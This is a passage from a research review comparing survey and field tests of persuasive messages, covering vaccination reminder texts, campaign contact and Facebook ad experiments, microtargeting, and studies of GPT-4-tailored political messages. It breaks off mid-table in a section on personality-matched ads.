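Tappin and Hewitt found only one study of health messages that tested the same texts in both a survey and the field. That study, *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021), ran its field test in early 2021 with UCLA Health, a large Californian health system that had begun inviting patients to book a COVID-19 vaccine. On the working day after their invitation, 93,354 patients who hadn't booked were randomly assigned to receive one of four reminder texts or none. The basic text said that the patient could get the vaccine and gave a booking link. The "ownership" text said that a vaccine had just become available to the patient and included the phrase "claim your dose". The other two were the basic and ownership texts with an added link to a two-minute video about COVID-19 and the vaccine.

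Of the patients who got no text, 13.9% were vaccinated at UCLA Health within four weeks. Texts raised this rate by an average of 3.57 percentage points. Ownership language added 1.09 points, and the video had no detectable effect. Dai and colleagues also asked 3,181 people online to imagine receiving one of the texts. In this survey, by contrast, the video slightly increased people's stated intention to get vaccinated, and ownership language had no detectable effect.

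Dai and colleagues conclude that responses to hypothetical messages should be treated with caution. Tappin and Hewitt are more positive, noting that the text that scored highest in the survey, which combined ownership language with the video, was also among the best in the field, so an agency that trusted the survey would have chosen well. The two texts with ownership language raised vaccination by about 4.1 percentage points, roughly 15% more than the average effect of the four texts.

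But this choice would have depended a lot on luck. In the online experiments, the two texts with the video scored highest and were barely distinguishable from each other. If the basic text with the video had happened to score higher, the agency would have sent a message about 15% worse than average. With only four texts, the results are compatible with a correlation of zero and with almost any other correlation.

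The same research group later tested texts about COVID-19 boosters. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action*, a member of the team says that approaches that looked promising online, or that experts expected to work, failed in the field, meaning that they did no better than a simple reminder. Reminders did increase vaccination, and ownership language again seemed to help. Earlier success in the field was a better guide to which wording would work than success in a survey.

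With so little evidence on health messages, Tappin and Hewitt turned to three larger studies from other areas. O'Keefe (2021) reviewed 317 studies that compared two messages on several outcomes. The message that did better on attitudes also did better on behavior in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%). For intentions the figure was 102 of 109 (94%). These percentages can be converted into correlations. If two measures of a message's effect have a correlation ρ and follow a bell curve, they agree on which of two messages is better with probability

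½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.85 gives 82% agreement, and 94% requires about 0.98. So asking people what they think or intend, instead of watching what they do, seems to lose little information about which message is better. But a survey also makes people look at the message, and often recruits different people from those the campaign wants to reach. Each further difference probably lowers the correlation, so 0.85 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

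Coppock and Green (2015) compared survey or laboratory results with field results for 12 topics in political behavior and found a rank correlation of 0.73. A high correlation is easier to get across different topics than across versions of the same message, because effects differ more between topics. If the effects of a campaign's messages differed only a third as much as the effects in those 12 studies, and field results still scattered as widely around what the surveys predict, the correlation would fall to about 0.34.

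The study by Hainmueller and colleagues (2015) has the most data but is the furthest from message testing. Some Swiss towns used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Ten years later, the researchers asked survey respondents to decide on hypothetical applicants. The survey predicted how likely each real applicant was to be accepted, with an average correlation of 0.5, which is impressive after ten years. But voters judging an applicant's age or education are using preferences they already have, and these may be easier to reproduce in a survey than the effect of a sentence in a text message.

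Tappin and Hewitt's guess of 0.5 therefore looks a little high for text reminders, and there is no direct evidence on the correlation for social media videos. A correlation of 0.3 would be just as defensible. At that value, a $105,000 campaign would gain about 2% from the small test and about 1% from the larger one, which hardly justifies the effort. A campaign with several times the budget would still clearly benefit from testing.

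### When people don't look

Fewer than 21% of the patients in the UCLA trial watched the video, while everyone assigned to it in the online survey had to watch it. That difference may be enough to explain why the video helped only in the survey.

Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, show more directly that attention can be the obstacle for political mail. A nonprofit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change mailed postcards with messages based on earlier survey experiments, but they didn't change key climate attitudes. Identical postcards did change attitudes in a later survey, but only when the survey required participants' attention. In another real campaign, postcards with eye-catching scratch-off panels worked no better than ordinary ones.

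Inattention in the field can make a survey test less useful in two ways. If people ignore all the messages equally, the survey may still rank them correctly, but choosing the better message gains little because none has much effect. This could be what happened to the climate postcards. If some messages need more attention than others, as a two-minute video does, the ranking also changes and the survey picks the wrong message. A survey that lets people skip or scroll past the message should better match the field in both effect size and ranking. When Carnes and Henderson didn't require attention, their survey produced the same disappointing result as the mail campaign.

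### Testing many messages in the field

Organizations that already message millions of people can skip the survey and test in the field. In a megastudy, researchers test many interventions at once on the same population and outcome. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) describe one in *A guide to megastudies*. Its organizers asked about 100 behavioral scientists for proposals, received more than 30 designs, and chose nine, which gave them 22 ways of reminding Walmart pharmacy patients to get a flu shot. They randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to receive one of these reminders or no message.

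*A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) found that all 22 reminders it tested raised vaccination rates compared with sending nothing. The average increase over three months was 2.0 percentage points, or 6.8% in relative terms. The most effective reminder was a pair of texts, sent three days apart, that told patients a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor laypeople predicted that it would win. Political consultants similarly failed to predict which messages would persuade voters.

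In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman and colleagues (2024) later tested reminder texts for COVID-19 boosters among over 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients. The texts differed only slightly in effect, and offering a free ride to the pharmacy added nothing measurable. The UCLA texts didn't differ much either. Those with ownership language were about half a point above the average effect of 3.57 points and the others about half a point below. This is a relative spread of roughly 0.15, which is less than half of Tappin and Hewitt's best guess of 0.4.

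This makes sense if reminders work mainly by reminding people. Every version does that, so the wording can change only a small part of the effect. Messages meant to change people's minds might differ more. Either way, a health agency probably gains more by sending any decent reminder than by finding the best one. But it shouldn't expect the reminder to do as well as those at Walmart. Kappes, Toma and colleagues (2023), in *Using communication to boost vaccination*, reviewed evaluations of eight large vaccination programs. Two found statistically significant gains, of only 0.59 and 0.16 points. The paper advises agencies to expect smaller effects than academic studies report.

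Researchers could have learned a lot about the survey–field correlation if someone had also tested the Walmart study's 22 reminders in a survey. Tappin and Hewitt note that large field experiments on health messages have typically not included a survey test. They propose a "parallel megastudy", which would test one set of messages in a survey and in the field at the same time. It would also show whether the relative spread is the same in both settings, as their model assumes. Nobody appears to have published such a study yet.

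The survey half would cost only about $17,000. If the reminders' effects in a survey have a spread of 0.04 SDs, about 1,000 respondents per message would give a test reliability of 0.8. Testing 22 messages and a control group would then take 23,000 people, at $0.75 each. The survey wouldn't have to run at the same time as the field experiment, since the Swiss survey came ten years after the votes it predicted. But one such study would leave the correlation between survey and field effects uncertain. Even if researchers measured all 22 effects perfectly in both settings and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.76. At the bottom of that range, neither of the two tests would pay for itself on a $105,000 budget.

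## Whole campaigns measured in the field

The number of votes a campaign gains from testing its ads depends on how many votes an average ad wins outside the lab. Researchers measure such effects by randomly choosing which voters, households or precincts receive a real campaign's mail, calls, visits or ads, then comparing how the chosen and unchosen groups vote or say they will vote.

### 49 experiments on contacting voters

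Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies with nine new experiments of their own. They conclude that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising persuade people in US general elections is zero. The earlier studies give these averages, in percentage points:

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
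|---|---|---|
| General elections, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The estimate in the first row is equivalent to persuading about one voter in 800, and its upper limit to about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman also heard of at least five experiments with null results that nobody wrote up, so the true average may be even lower.

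However, the first row depends mostly on one large mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. A meta-analysis weights each estimate by its precision, and this one is so precise that it carries about 70% of the weight. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That interval includes both zero and the 0.85 points that Hewitt and colleagues found in surveys for 2020 presidential ads.

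Evidence on the media where campaigns spend most is especially thin. Only two of the 29 estimates concern television, and two concern online ads. The precision-weighted average is about −0.1 points for television (interval −1.6 to 1.5) and about 0.3 for online ads (−2.9 to 3.6). Kalla and Broockman say their best guess for both is also zero, but it rests more on their theory and on results for mail and canvassing than on experiments with ads.

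Their own nine experiments tested face-to-face conversations, which they expected to work better than other kinds of contact. They ran them with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation. The group first recruited voters to online surveys that seemed unconnected with the campaign. Its canvassers then visited these people and delivered either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message. Everyone who came to the door got a follow-up survey, so a null result couldn't be due to voters never receiving the message. Still, the average effect in the experiments measured close to the 2016 election was about −0.25 points, with a standard error of 1 point.

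Incompetent canvassers are an unlikely explanation, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman think campaigns can persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures because voters can't use party labels to choose. Their evidence is weaker for primaries than for ballot measures, since the seven primary estimates range from 0.4 to 42 points and the interval for their average includes zero.

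A few campaigns did persuade people close to a general election. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its position, then mailed them the incumbent's record, which many had misunderstood. The mailing moved their votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested the flyers attracted Black voters and repelled white ones, so the group dropped many white voters from its lists.

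A field test in North Carolina involved choosing the audience instead of the message. Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* reports that such targeting gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. These were the best results; across both races in both states, the retargeted canvassing had an average effect of about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The figures come from comparing changes over time between voters the canvassers reached and voters they didn't, which is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

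### Why early effects disappear

Campaigns seem to persuade people months before a general election, but the effect doesn't last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured the same voters twice. Three of these studies also tested the same tactic again near the election. The table shows effects in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
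|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Rick Perry for governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

The precision-weighted average effect is about 4 points in the early measurements and about −0.1 in the later ones (interval −2.2 to 1.9), so at least half of the early effect seems to have disappeared. The effect of Perry's television ads disappeared within a week.

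Part of the drop may be due to chance rather than forgetting. All four early estimates were statistically significant, while other early campaigns had no clear initial effect. In one experiment, none of the seven media tested, including cable television and Facebook ads, had a significant effect. Studies that stand out for a large first result will tend to have a smaller second one even if nothing fades, just as the winning message in a test tends to do worse afterward than it did in the test. If the true early effect was only 2 points, the later surveys could barely rule out that all of it lasted.

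Still, early effects could plausibly disappear even if nobody forgets what the ads said. As an election approaches, voters who missed the early ads hear the same facts from the news and from both campaigns, so the difference between them and the voters who saw the ads shrinks.

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested two explanations for campaigns' small effects. One is that partisans stay loyal whatever they learn. The other is that voters respond to new information, but one more message adds little to what they already know. The second explanation predicts larger effects for messages about candidates whom voters know less about. In four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 people and 291 messages, messages about Joe Biden had larger effects than messages about Donald Trump, the sitting president, whom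 voters knew more about.

A simple model shows how much prior knowledge could matter. Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is the unweighted average of everything they have heard about the candidate. A new message would then move the voter a fifth of the way towards it if they had already heard four things, but only a hundredth of the way if they had heard 99.

This could also explain why the 2018 ads for less prominent candidates had larger survey effects than the 2020 presidential ads, and why canvassing worked so well in a mayoral primary. Larger effects give little-known candidates another reason to test their ads, especially early on. But these experiments measured survey answers, and the gain may not show up in votes cast months later.

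### Whether repeated messages add up

Most of the 49 experiments tested only one or a few contacts, while real campaigns make many. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the pollster Mark Mellman, who compares such tests to giving people one potato chip and then checking their health. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up to a meaningful one.

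Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that controlled studies probably overstate campaign effects, because they isolate one element from the noise of real politics or take place when voters' party loyalties are not fully active.

The total impact of many small effects depends on how they fade. Suppose a campaign sends eight weekly messages, the last on election day, and each has the same initial effect. The table compares four possibilities.

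| How each message's effect fades | Left of the first message on election day | Total effect of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every two days | almost nothing | 1.1 times one message |
| Halves every ten days | 3% | 2.5 times |
| Falls to half within a week, then stays there | 50% | 4.5 times |
| Never fades | 100% | 8 times |

The Perry result resembles the first row, but other research supports something closer to the third. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which effects fell by about half over ten days and then held steady for up to a month. It also cites evidence that a second exposure to partisan news adds less than the first, which would lower every total in the table.

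Their own three experiments used partisan news rather than campaign ads. In the first, 7,393 people took a survey. Some read a short article for or against legalizing marijuana, with MSNBC or Fox News branding, and others read about grocery shopping. The researchers invited them back twice, a week apart, and 4,526 completed the third survey. The other two experiments used articles and a video clip about breaking up big technology companies. Some effects lasted more than a week, but the evidence for others was only suggestive.

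Baum and colleagues had also hoped to measure accumulation, but concluded that it would take an unrealistic number of respondents. Suppose a study randomly gives people a message in week one, in week two, in both weeks or in neither. The study would estimate a message's average effect by comparing two halves of the sample. Testing whether the second message works differently after a first one means comparing two differences, each between two quarters of the sample, so the standard error is twice as large. Detecting a difference as large as the message's own effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many.

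Randomizing a whole campaign is an easier way to study how the effects of messages accumulate, because it measures their total effect without separating each one's contribution.

### Eight months of tested ads

In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million on online ads to turn voters in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin against Trump and towards Biden. Before the campaign, it randomly chose a group of registered voters who would see none of its ads. It aimed the ads at people whom statistical models placed in the political middle and who were likely to follow politics little or to lack a college degree.

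Because Acronym later lost some of its records, Aggarwal and colleagues could analyze only voters aged 18 to 55 who met certain other criteria. This left 1,711,547 people assigned to see the ads and 287,735 assigned not to. Facebook could find accounts for about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach. They saw an average of 754 ads over eight months, at $4.46 per person, so the potato chip objection hardly applies.

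The supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports that Acronym also tested ads on Facebook and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. It looked for the ads that most reduced approval of Trump or raised approval of Biden, used the results to allocate its spending, and identified a few ads that seemed to backfire. Three surveys during the year also found that the campaign as a whole had positive effects on opinion. The analysis plan predicted that these effects would influence who voted.

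Together, the 754 ads had no detectable average effect on turnout. Turnout was 54.6% in both groups, and the estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Dividing by the 60% match rate gives an effect of about −0.1 points among people who could see the ads, with an upper limit of about 0.3 points.

The average may combine opposite effects on the two candidates' supporters. The campaign raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. This 0.7-point difference is only just statistically significant (P = 0.036), and Aggarwal and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing data on early voting. The difference was 1.0 points for early votes, but slightly favored Trump for votes cast in person. That would fit the idea that ads work before voters have heard everything, but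 the researchers call the result exploratory.

Even if the opposite effects are real, they are an expensive way to win votes. The Biden leaners scored 30 to 40 on a scale of support for Trump. If a score of 35 means a 35% chance of preferring Trump, then 100 extra voters from this group give Biden a net gain of only 30 votes. Under the same assumption for Trump leaners, 1,000 people from these two groups yield about one net vote for Biden, and reaching them costs about $2,700 at a 60% match rate. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that ordinary television advertising wins a net vote for $200.

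This calculation counts only changes in turnout. The experiment can't show how many people the ads persuaded to switch candidates, because public records show who voted but not for whom. Thousands could have switched without changing turnout. The experiment also can't distinguish Trump leaners who came to dislike him from those who merely lost enthusiasm.

The experiment also can't show what Acronym gained by testing, since no group saw a campaign of untested ads. The control group also saw political ads from other organizations. Acronym paid for only 0.68% of Facebook advertising on federal races that year, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. A campaign with less competition might have had a larger effect.

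*Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) describes three randomized trials of ads meant to get underrepresented groups to register. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registration.

### Taking the ads away

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied every campaign's ads at once. Working with Meta, they removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks before the 2020 election and replaced them with other ads. The sample was 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, about three quarters of whom completed the final survey. The researchers asked participants how they had voted, which the Acronym researchers had not done.

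The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, while the median user saw nine. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinion of the candidates. These are the main results for Facebook, where a positive number means that the outcome rose when the ads disappeared:

| Outcome | Effect of removing ads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
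| Opinion of Trump, in SDs | 0.002 | −0.014 to 0.017 |
| Net votes for Trump per 100 people | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.6 |
| Reported turnout, in points | −1.2 | −2.7 to 0.2 |

The result for opinion of Trump is very precise, but the voting results are less so. This is easy to miss because the paper reports some limits in the wrong unit. It reports that the study ruled out turnout effects above "0.0069 percentage points", but this number is a proportion, so the limit is 0.69 points. That limit also applies only to decreases in turnout, and the interval in the table includes increases of up to 2.7 points.

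An experiment that removes all ads removes both sides' ads, so an overall effect of zero doesn't mean that neither side's ads worked. If each side's ads won over 1% of voters from the other, the experiment would show no overall effect, and it would still show none if both sides made their ads 20% better by testing them.

Allcott and colleagues could partly separate the effects of the two parties' ads, because Democrats saw mostly Democratic ads and Republicans mostly Republican ones. They estimate that the ads gained each user's own party about 2.0 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. At the prices campaigns paid, this is about 14 votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30. They cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television ads. The intervals are wide enough to include both no effect and ads several times more cost-effective than television.

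The ads were probably not very effective. A party can gain votes among its own supporters by raising their turnout or by keeping them from defecting, but the estimated effect on turnout, based on official records, was slightly negative. Only 26% of the presidential ads were meant to persuade, while 46% asked for donations.

A more drastic experiment on the same election gave a similar result. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that staying off both platforms in the final weeks before the vote had little or no effect on people's political views.

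The Acronym and Meta experiments both took place in a presidential race in which most voters had firm opinions of at least one candidate, so they are weak evidence about referendums, primaries or low-profile elections.

### What 0.2 points is worth

These results rule out large effects in presidential elections, but a small effect can decide a close race. In the Senate campaign's example, an effect of 0.2 percentage points gains the votes of 2,000 people in a million. The campaign's lead grows by 2,000 votes if those people would otherwise have stayed home, and by 4,000 if they would have voted for the opponent, who also loses their votes.

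George W. Bush won Florida and the presidency by 537 votes in 2000, so 4,000 votes would have been far more than enough to change the result. Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes in 2020. To reverse that result, a campaign would have needed to move about 2.6 million people by 0.2 points, and about 3.4 million people voted in the state. An effect of this size can therefore change the result only in extremely close elections, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be.

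None of the studies can rule out an effect of 0.2 percentage points. The confidence interval for the effect of contact close to general elections extends to 0.55 points, or 5,500 people in a million. If removing the Facebook ads had changed votes by 0.2 points, Allcott and colleagues would have had about a 7% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if there were no effect. The Acronym experiment, with two million people, had about a 40% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect on turnout.

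Researchers can study turnout on this scale because public records show who voted. In Progressive Turnout Project and The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards* (2023), the experiment covered 5.3 million voters. Studying persuasion usually requires asking people how they voted. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of people who must answer in each of two equal groups is about

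15.7 × (residual SD / effect)²

The residual SD of 15 points assumed earlier for presidential ads is optimistic. The intervals in the Facebook study imply an SD of about 35 points on a scale where switching candidates counts as 100. The table shows how many people would have to answer in total.

| What the trial has to detect | Residual SD of 15 points | Residual SD of 35 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points, everyone reached | 176,000 | 960,000 |
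| 0.2 points, 60% reached | 490,000 | 2.7 million |
| An ad worth 0.24 points against one worth 0.20 | 4.4 million | 24 million |

A very well-funded study could detect the effect in the first row, at least with the lower SD. The last row is the 20% selection gain from the Senate campaign example, and confirming it in the field would take more respondents than most states have voters. A campaign that tests its ads could therefore gain 400 votes per million people reached and never be able to detect the gain.

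A trial could avoid surveys by randomly assigning whole precincts and using official vote counts, but precincts differ so much that it would need a great many. It could also compare campaigns instead of single ads, for example by running tested ads in some districts and untested ones in others. Kalla and Broockman suggest that party committees randomly assign strategies to districts, though to measure a campaign's total effect rather than the gain from testing.

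## Matching messages to people's traits

Different people may respond to different messages, and a test that picks one winner for everybody doesn't measure those differences. Microtargeting shows people different messages based on data about their traits, such as age, party or personality. If it works well, a campaign could persuade more people without writing a better message.

A fair test of microtargeting compares it with showing everyone the single message that has the largest average effect. A campaign that has tested its messages can always use that message without data about individuals. Many studies compare microtargeting with something weaker, which explains a good part of the disagreement about whether it works.

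### When different people need different messages

Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points, for two situations.

| Situation | Message | Young voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both groups | A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Same winner in both groups | B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Different winners | A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
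| Different winners | B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

When message A works best in both groups, microtargeting gains nothing because everyone gets A anyway, even though young voters are twice as easy to persuade. The campaign might save money by contacting only young voters, but that is choosing an audience, not matching messages. When A works best for young voters and B works best for older voters, sending each group its best message has an average effect of 2.5 points, 25% more than sending everyone A.

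The same plan looks much better against weaker comparisons. It does 43% better than picking a message at random for each person and 150% better than giving each group the wrong message. Comparing with a random message can make useless data look valuable. When message A works best in both groups, microtargeting beats a random message by 33%, but the whole gain comes from choosing A.

A simple model shows how much the groups have to disagree before matching is worth much. Take the Senate campaign's five ads, with an average effect of two points, and split each ad's effect into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that is specific to each group. The shared part varies between ads with an SD of τ, and the group-specific part with an SD of σ. If the campaign knows the true effects and picks the best of k ads for each group, it does E(k) × √(τ² + σ²) better than an average ad. If it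 has to use one ad for G equally large groups, the group-specific parts partly cancel out, and its advantage is only E(k) × √(τ² + σ²/G). Microtargeting gains the difference:

E(k) × [√(τ² + σ²) − √(τ² + σ²/G)]

A real campaign has to estimate which ad each group responds to best. The table shows the gain over the best single ad when τ is one point, first with perfect knowledge of how each group responds and then with a test in which 2,400 people watch each ad. After the test, the campaign picks each group's ad using only that group's answers.

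| Group-specific SD (σ) | Groups | Gain with perfect knowledge | Gain after a real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 | 2% | −3% |
| 1 point | 2 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 points | 2 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 point | 16 | 14% | −11% |

Microtargeting gains little unless the groups disagree a lot. Using more traits raises the possible gain but makes it harder to achieve. Four yes-or-no traits divide people into 16 groups, which leaves only 150 viewers per ad in each group, so the campaign chooses mostly by luck. A good statistical model avoids most of the losses in the last column by also giving weight to answers from people outside each group, but it will then often recommend the same ad for most people.

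### A model that learned from test results

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used the fair comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They began in 2022 with an online experiment on more than 23,000 people, as described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They randomly assigned each person either to get basic information about a policy or to watch one of many video ads about it. One set of ads supported the US Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's proposed immigration reform. The other argued against a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

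The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the answers to predict which ad would work best on a person with given traits. In a new experiment, they randomly assigned over 5,000 people to get only the basic information, the ad with the best overall result, an ad chosen at random, or the ad the model picked for them. Versions of the model used one to four traits, such as party, age or moral values.

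On average, the model's picks were about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad, but most of this advantage came from one policy, immigration. Matched immigration ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. For basic income, no approach clearly did best. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that both random and optimized ads changed opinions of basic income, while attitudes to immigration shifted clearly only with microtargeting.

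This also makes the "more than twice" result less impressive. If the best single ad on immigration had no clear effect, the ratio's denominator is small and uncertain, and an estimate that was slightly too low by chance would greatly inflate the ratio. In the model above, matching produces a gain of only 15% even when groups disagree strongly. Gains of 70% or 100% would require ads that work well on some people and do almost nothing, or backfire, with others. That is plausible for immigration, but there is no reason to expect it for most issues.

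Matching on a single trait worked as well as matching on several, so a campaign may not need a large database of personal information to match messages to people. Knowing their party could be enough. Other traits may still matter, since even 23,000 respondents, divided among many ads, may be too few to discover which combinations of traits do.

In Tappin and colleagues' second experiment, the model chose which policy each person would see an ad about, rather than choosing among ads about one policy. This was slightly less effective than showing everyone the same pretested ad, though both approaches clearly beat untested ads. In this case, a campaign could have got the whole gain from ordinary message testing.

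*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), an earlier experiment, can't separate those two sources of gain. It showed people one of five ads attacking Biden during the 2020 presidential election and trained a model to assign the ads to new people. The study's slides, *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, report effects of 8.7 and 7.1 points in one subgroup. But the study compared the model's assignments with random ones, so the model might have done well just by avoiding the weak ads.

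### Messages tailored by language models

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a fixed set. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, the most powerful public model at the time, in an experiment on 8,587 people. A web application added one to nine of a person's traits to GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 immediately wrote that person a message of about 200 words. Other participants got an untailored message, a message tailored to traits they didn't have, or no persuasive message.

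These are the effects in percentage points, relative to the control group:

| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Tailoring did significantly worse than the untailored message on China and NATO. The average difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.85 points better, so the results are consistent with a gain from tailoring of at most about 14%. Giving GPT-4 more traits didn't clearly help either. Each additional trait changed the effect by an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine traits did no better than messages based on one.

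Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4's messages may have reflected stereotypes of particular groups rather than their actual beliefs. The second explanation fits a difference between this experiment and the one by Tappin and colleagues. Their model was based on thousands of test results, while GPT-4 had to predict without such data what would persuade, say, an older religious Democrat. Political professionals are bad at predicting which messages work, and GPT-4 may have been too.

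*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024 that also used GPT-4. One, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, if they had one. It wrote either a generic message or one tailored to the person's background and opinions, or it held a six-turn conversation in one of two styles. Most of these treatments changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one.

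A possible reason is that GPT-4 changed the presentation for each reader but kept the same argument. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, even though the full texts differed.

However, these experiments are weaker evidence against tailoring than they appear. With just over 300 people per group, they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. Making a message 30% more persuasive would be a larger gain than most message tests deliver, but if the generic message moves people by 3 points, that gain is only 0.9 points and would probably go undetected.

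Newer tests have had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used GPT-4.5 to write short social media posts for six cancer charities. They sorted people into 24 types by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and let each person divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were written for the reader's type, some for a different type, and some for a general audience. People also wrote posts for comparison.

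In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts didn't raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. That is a relative increase of 23%, or about a quarter of a cent. These figures combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. The second experiment reused the GPT-4.5 posts but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Better human posts may therefore partly explain the improvement over the first experiment, although the second found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 and human posts in how much personalization helped.

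*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters to parents about climate change. A letter from the reader's own future child did no better than one from a generic future person at increasing support for climate policies or donations. However, neither letter beat a plain factual message, so the letters may have had little effect for personalization to improve.

*Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which personalization also had a small effect in chatbot conversations compared with model size, post-training and prompting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found only a small association between how much models tailored their messages and how much people changed their minds.

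Researchers have still studied tailoring much less than AI persuasion in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use generic messages. Nobody seems to have published a randomized test of tailored messages from a model released in 2026. Current models may understand their readers better than GPT-4 did, but they may also write better generic messages, which tailored messages have to outperform.

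### Matching ads to personality

The most famous evidence for microtargeting comes from commercial ads on Facebook. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Because they couldn't give these people personality tests, they aimed ads at users who liked pages that, according to earlier data, extraverts or introverts tend to like.

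A beauty retailer, for example, wrote one ad for extraverts and one for introverts, and showed both ads to both audiences. A campaign for a crossword app did the same with openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination. The third campaign advertised a puzzle game to an audience likely to be introverted and compared an ad written for introverts with the standard ad.

The absolute gains in the table are estimates that assume each campaign's matched ads and comparison ads reached equal numbers of people.

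| Product | Matched ad compared with | Outcome | Relative gain | Extra responses per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Mismatched ad | Purchases | 54% | 5 |
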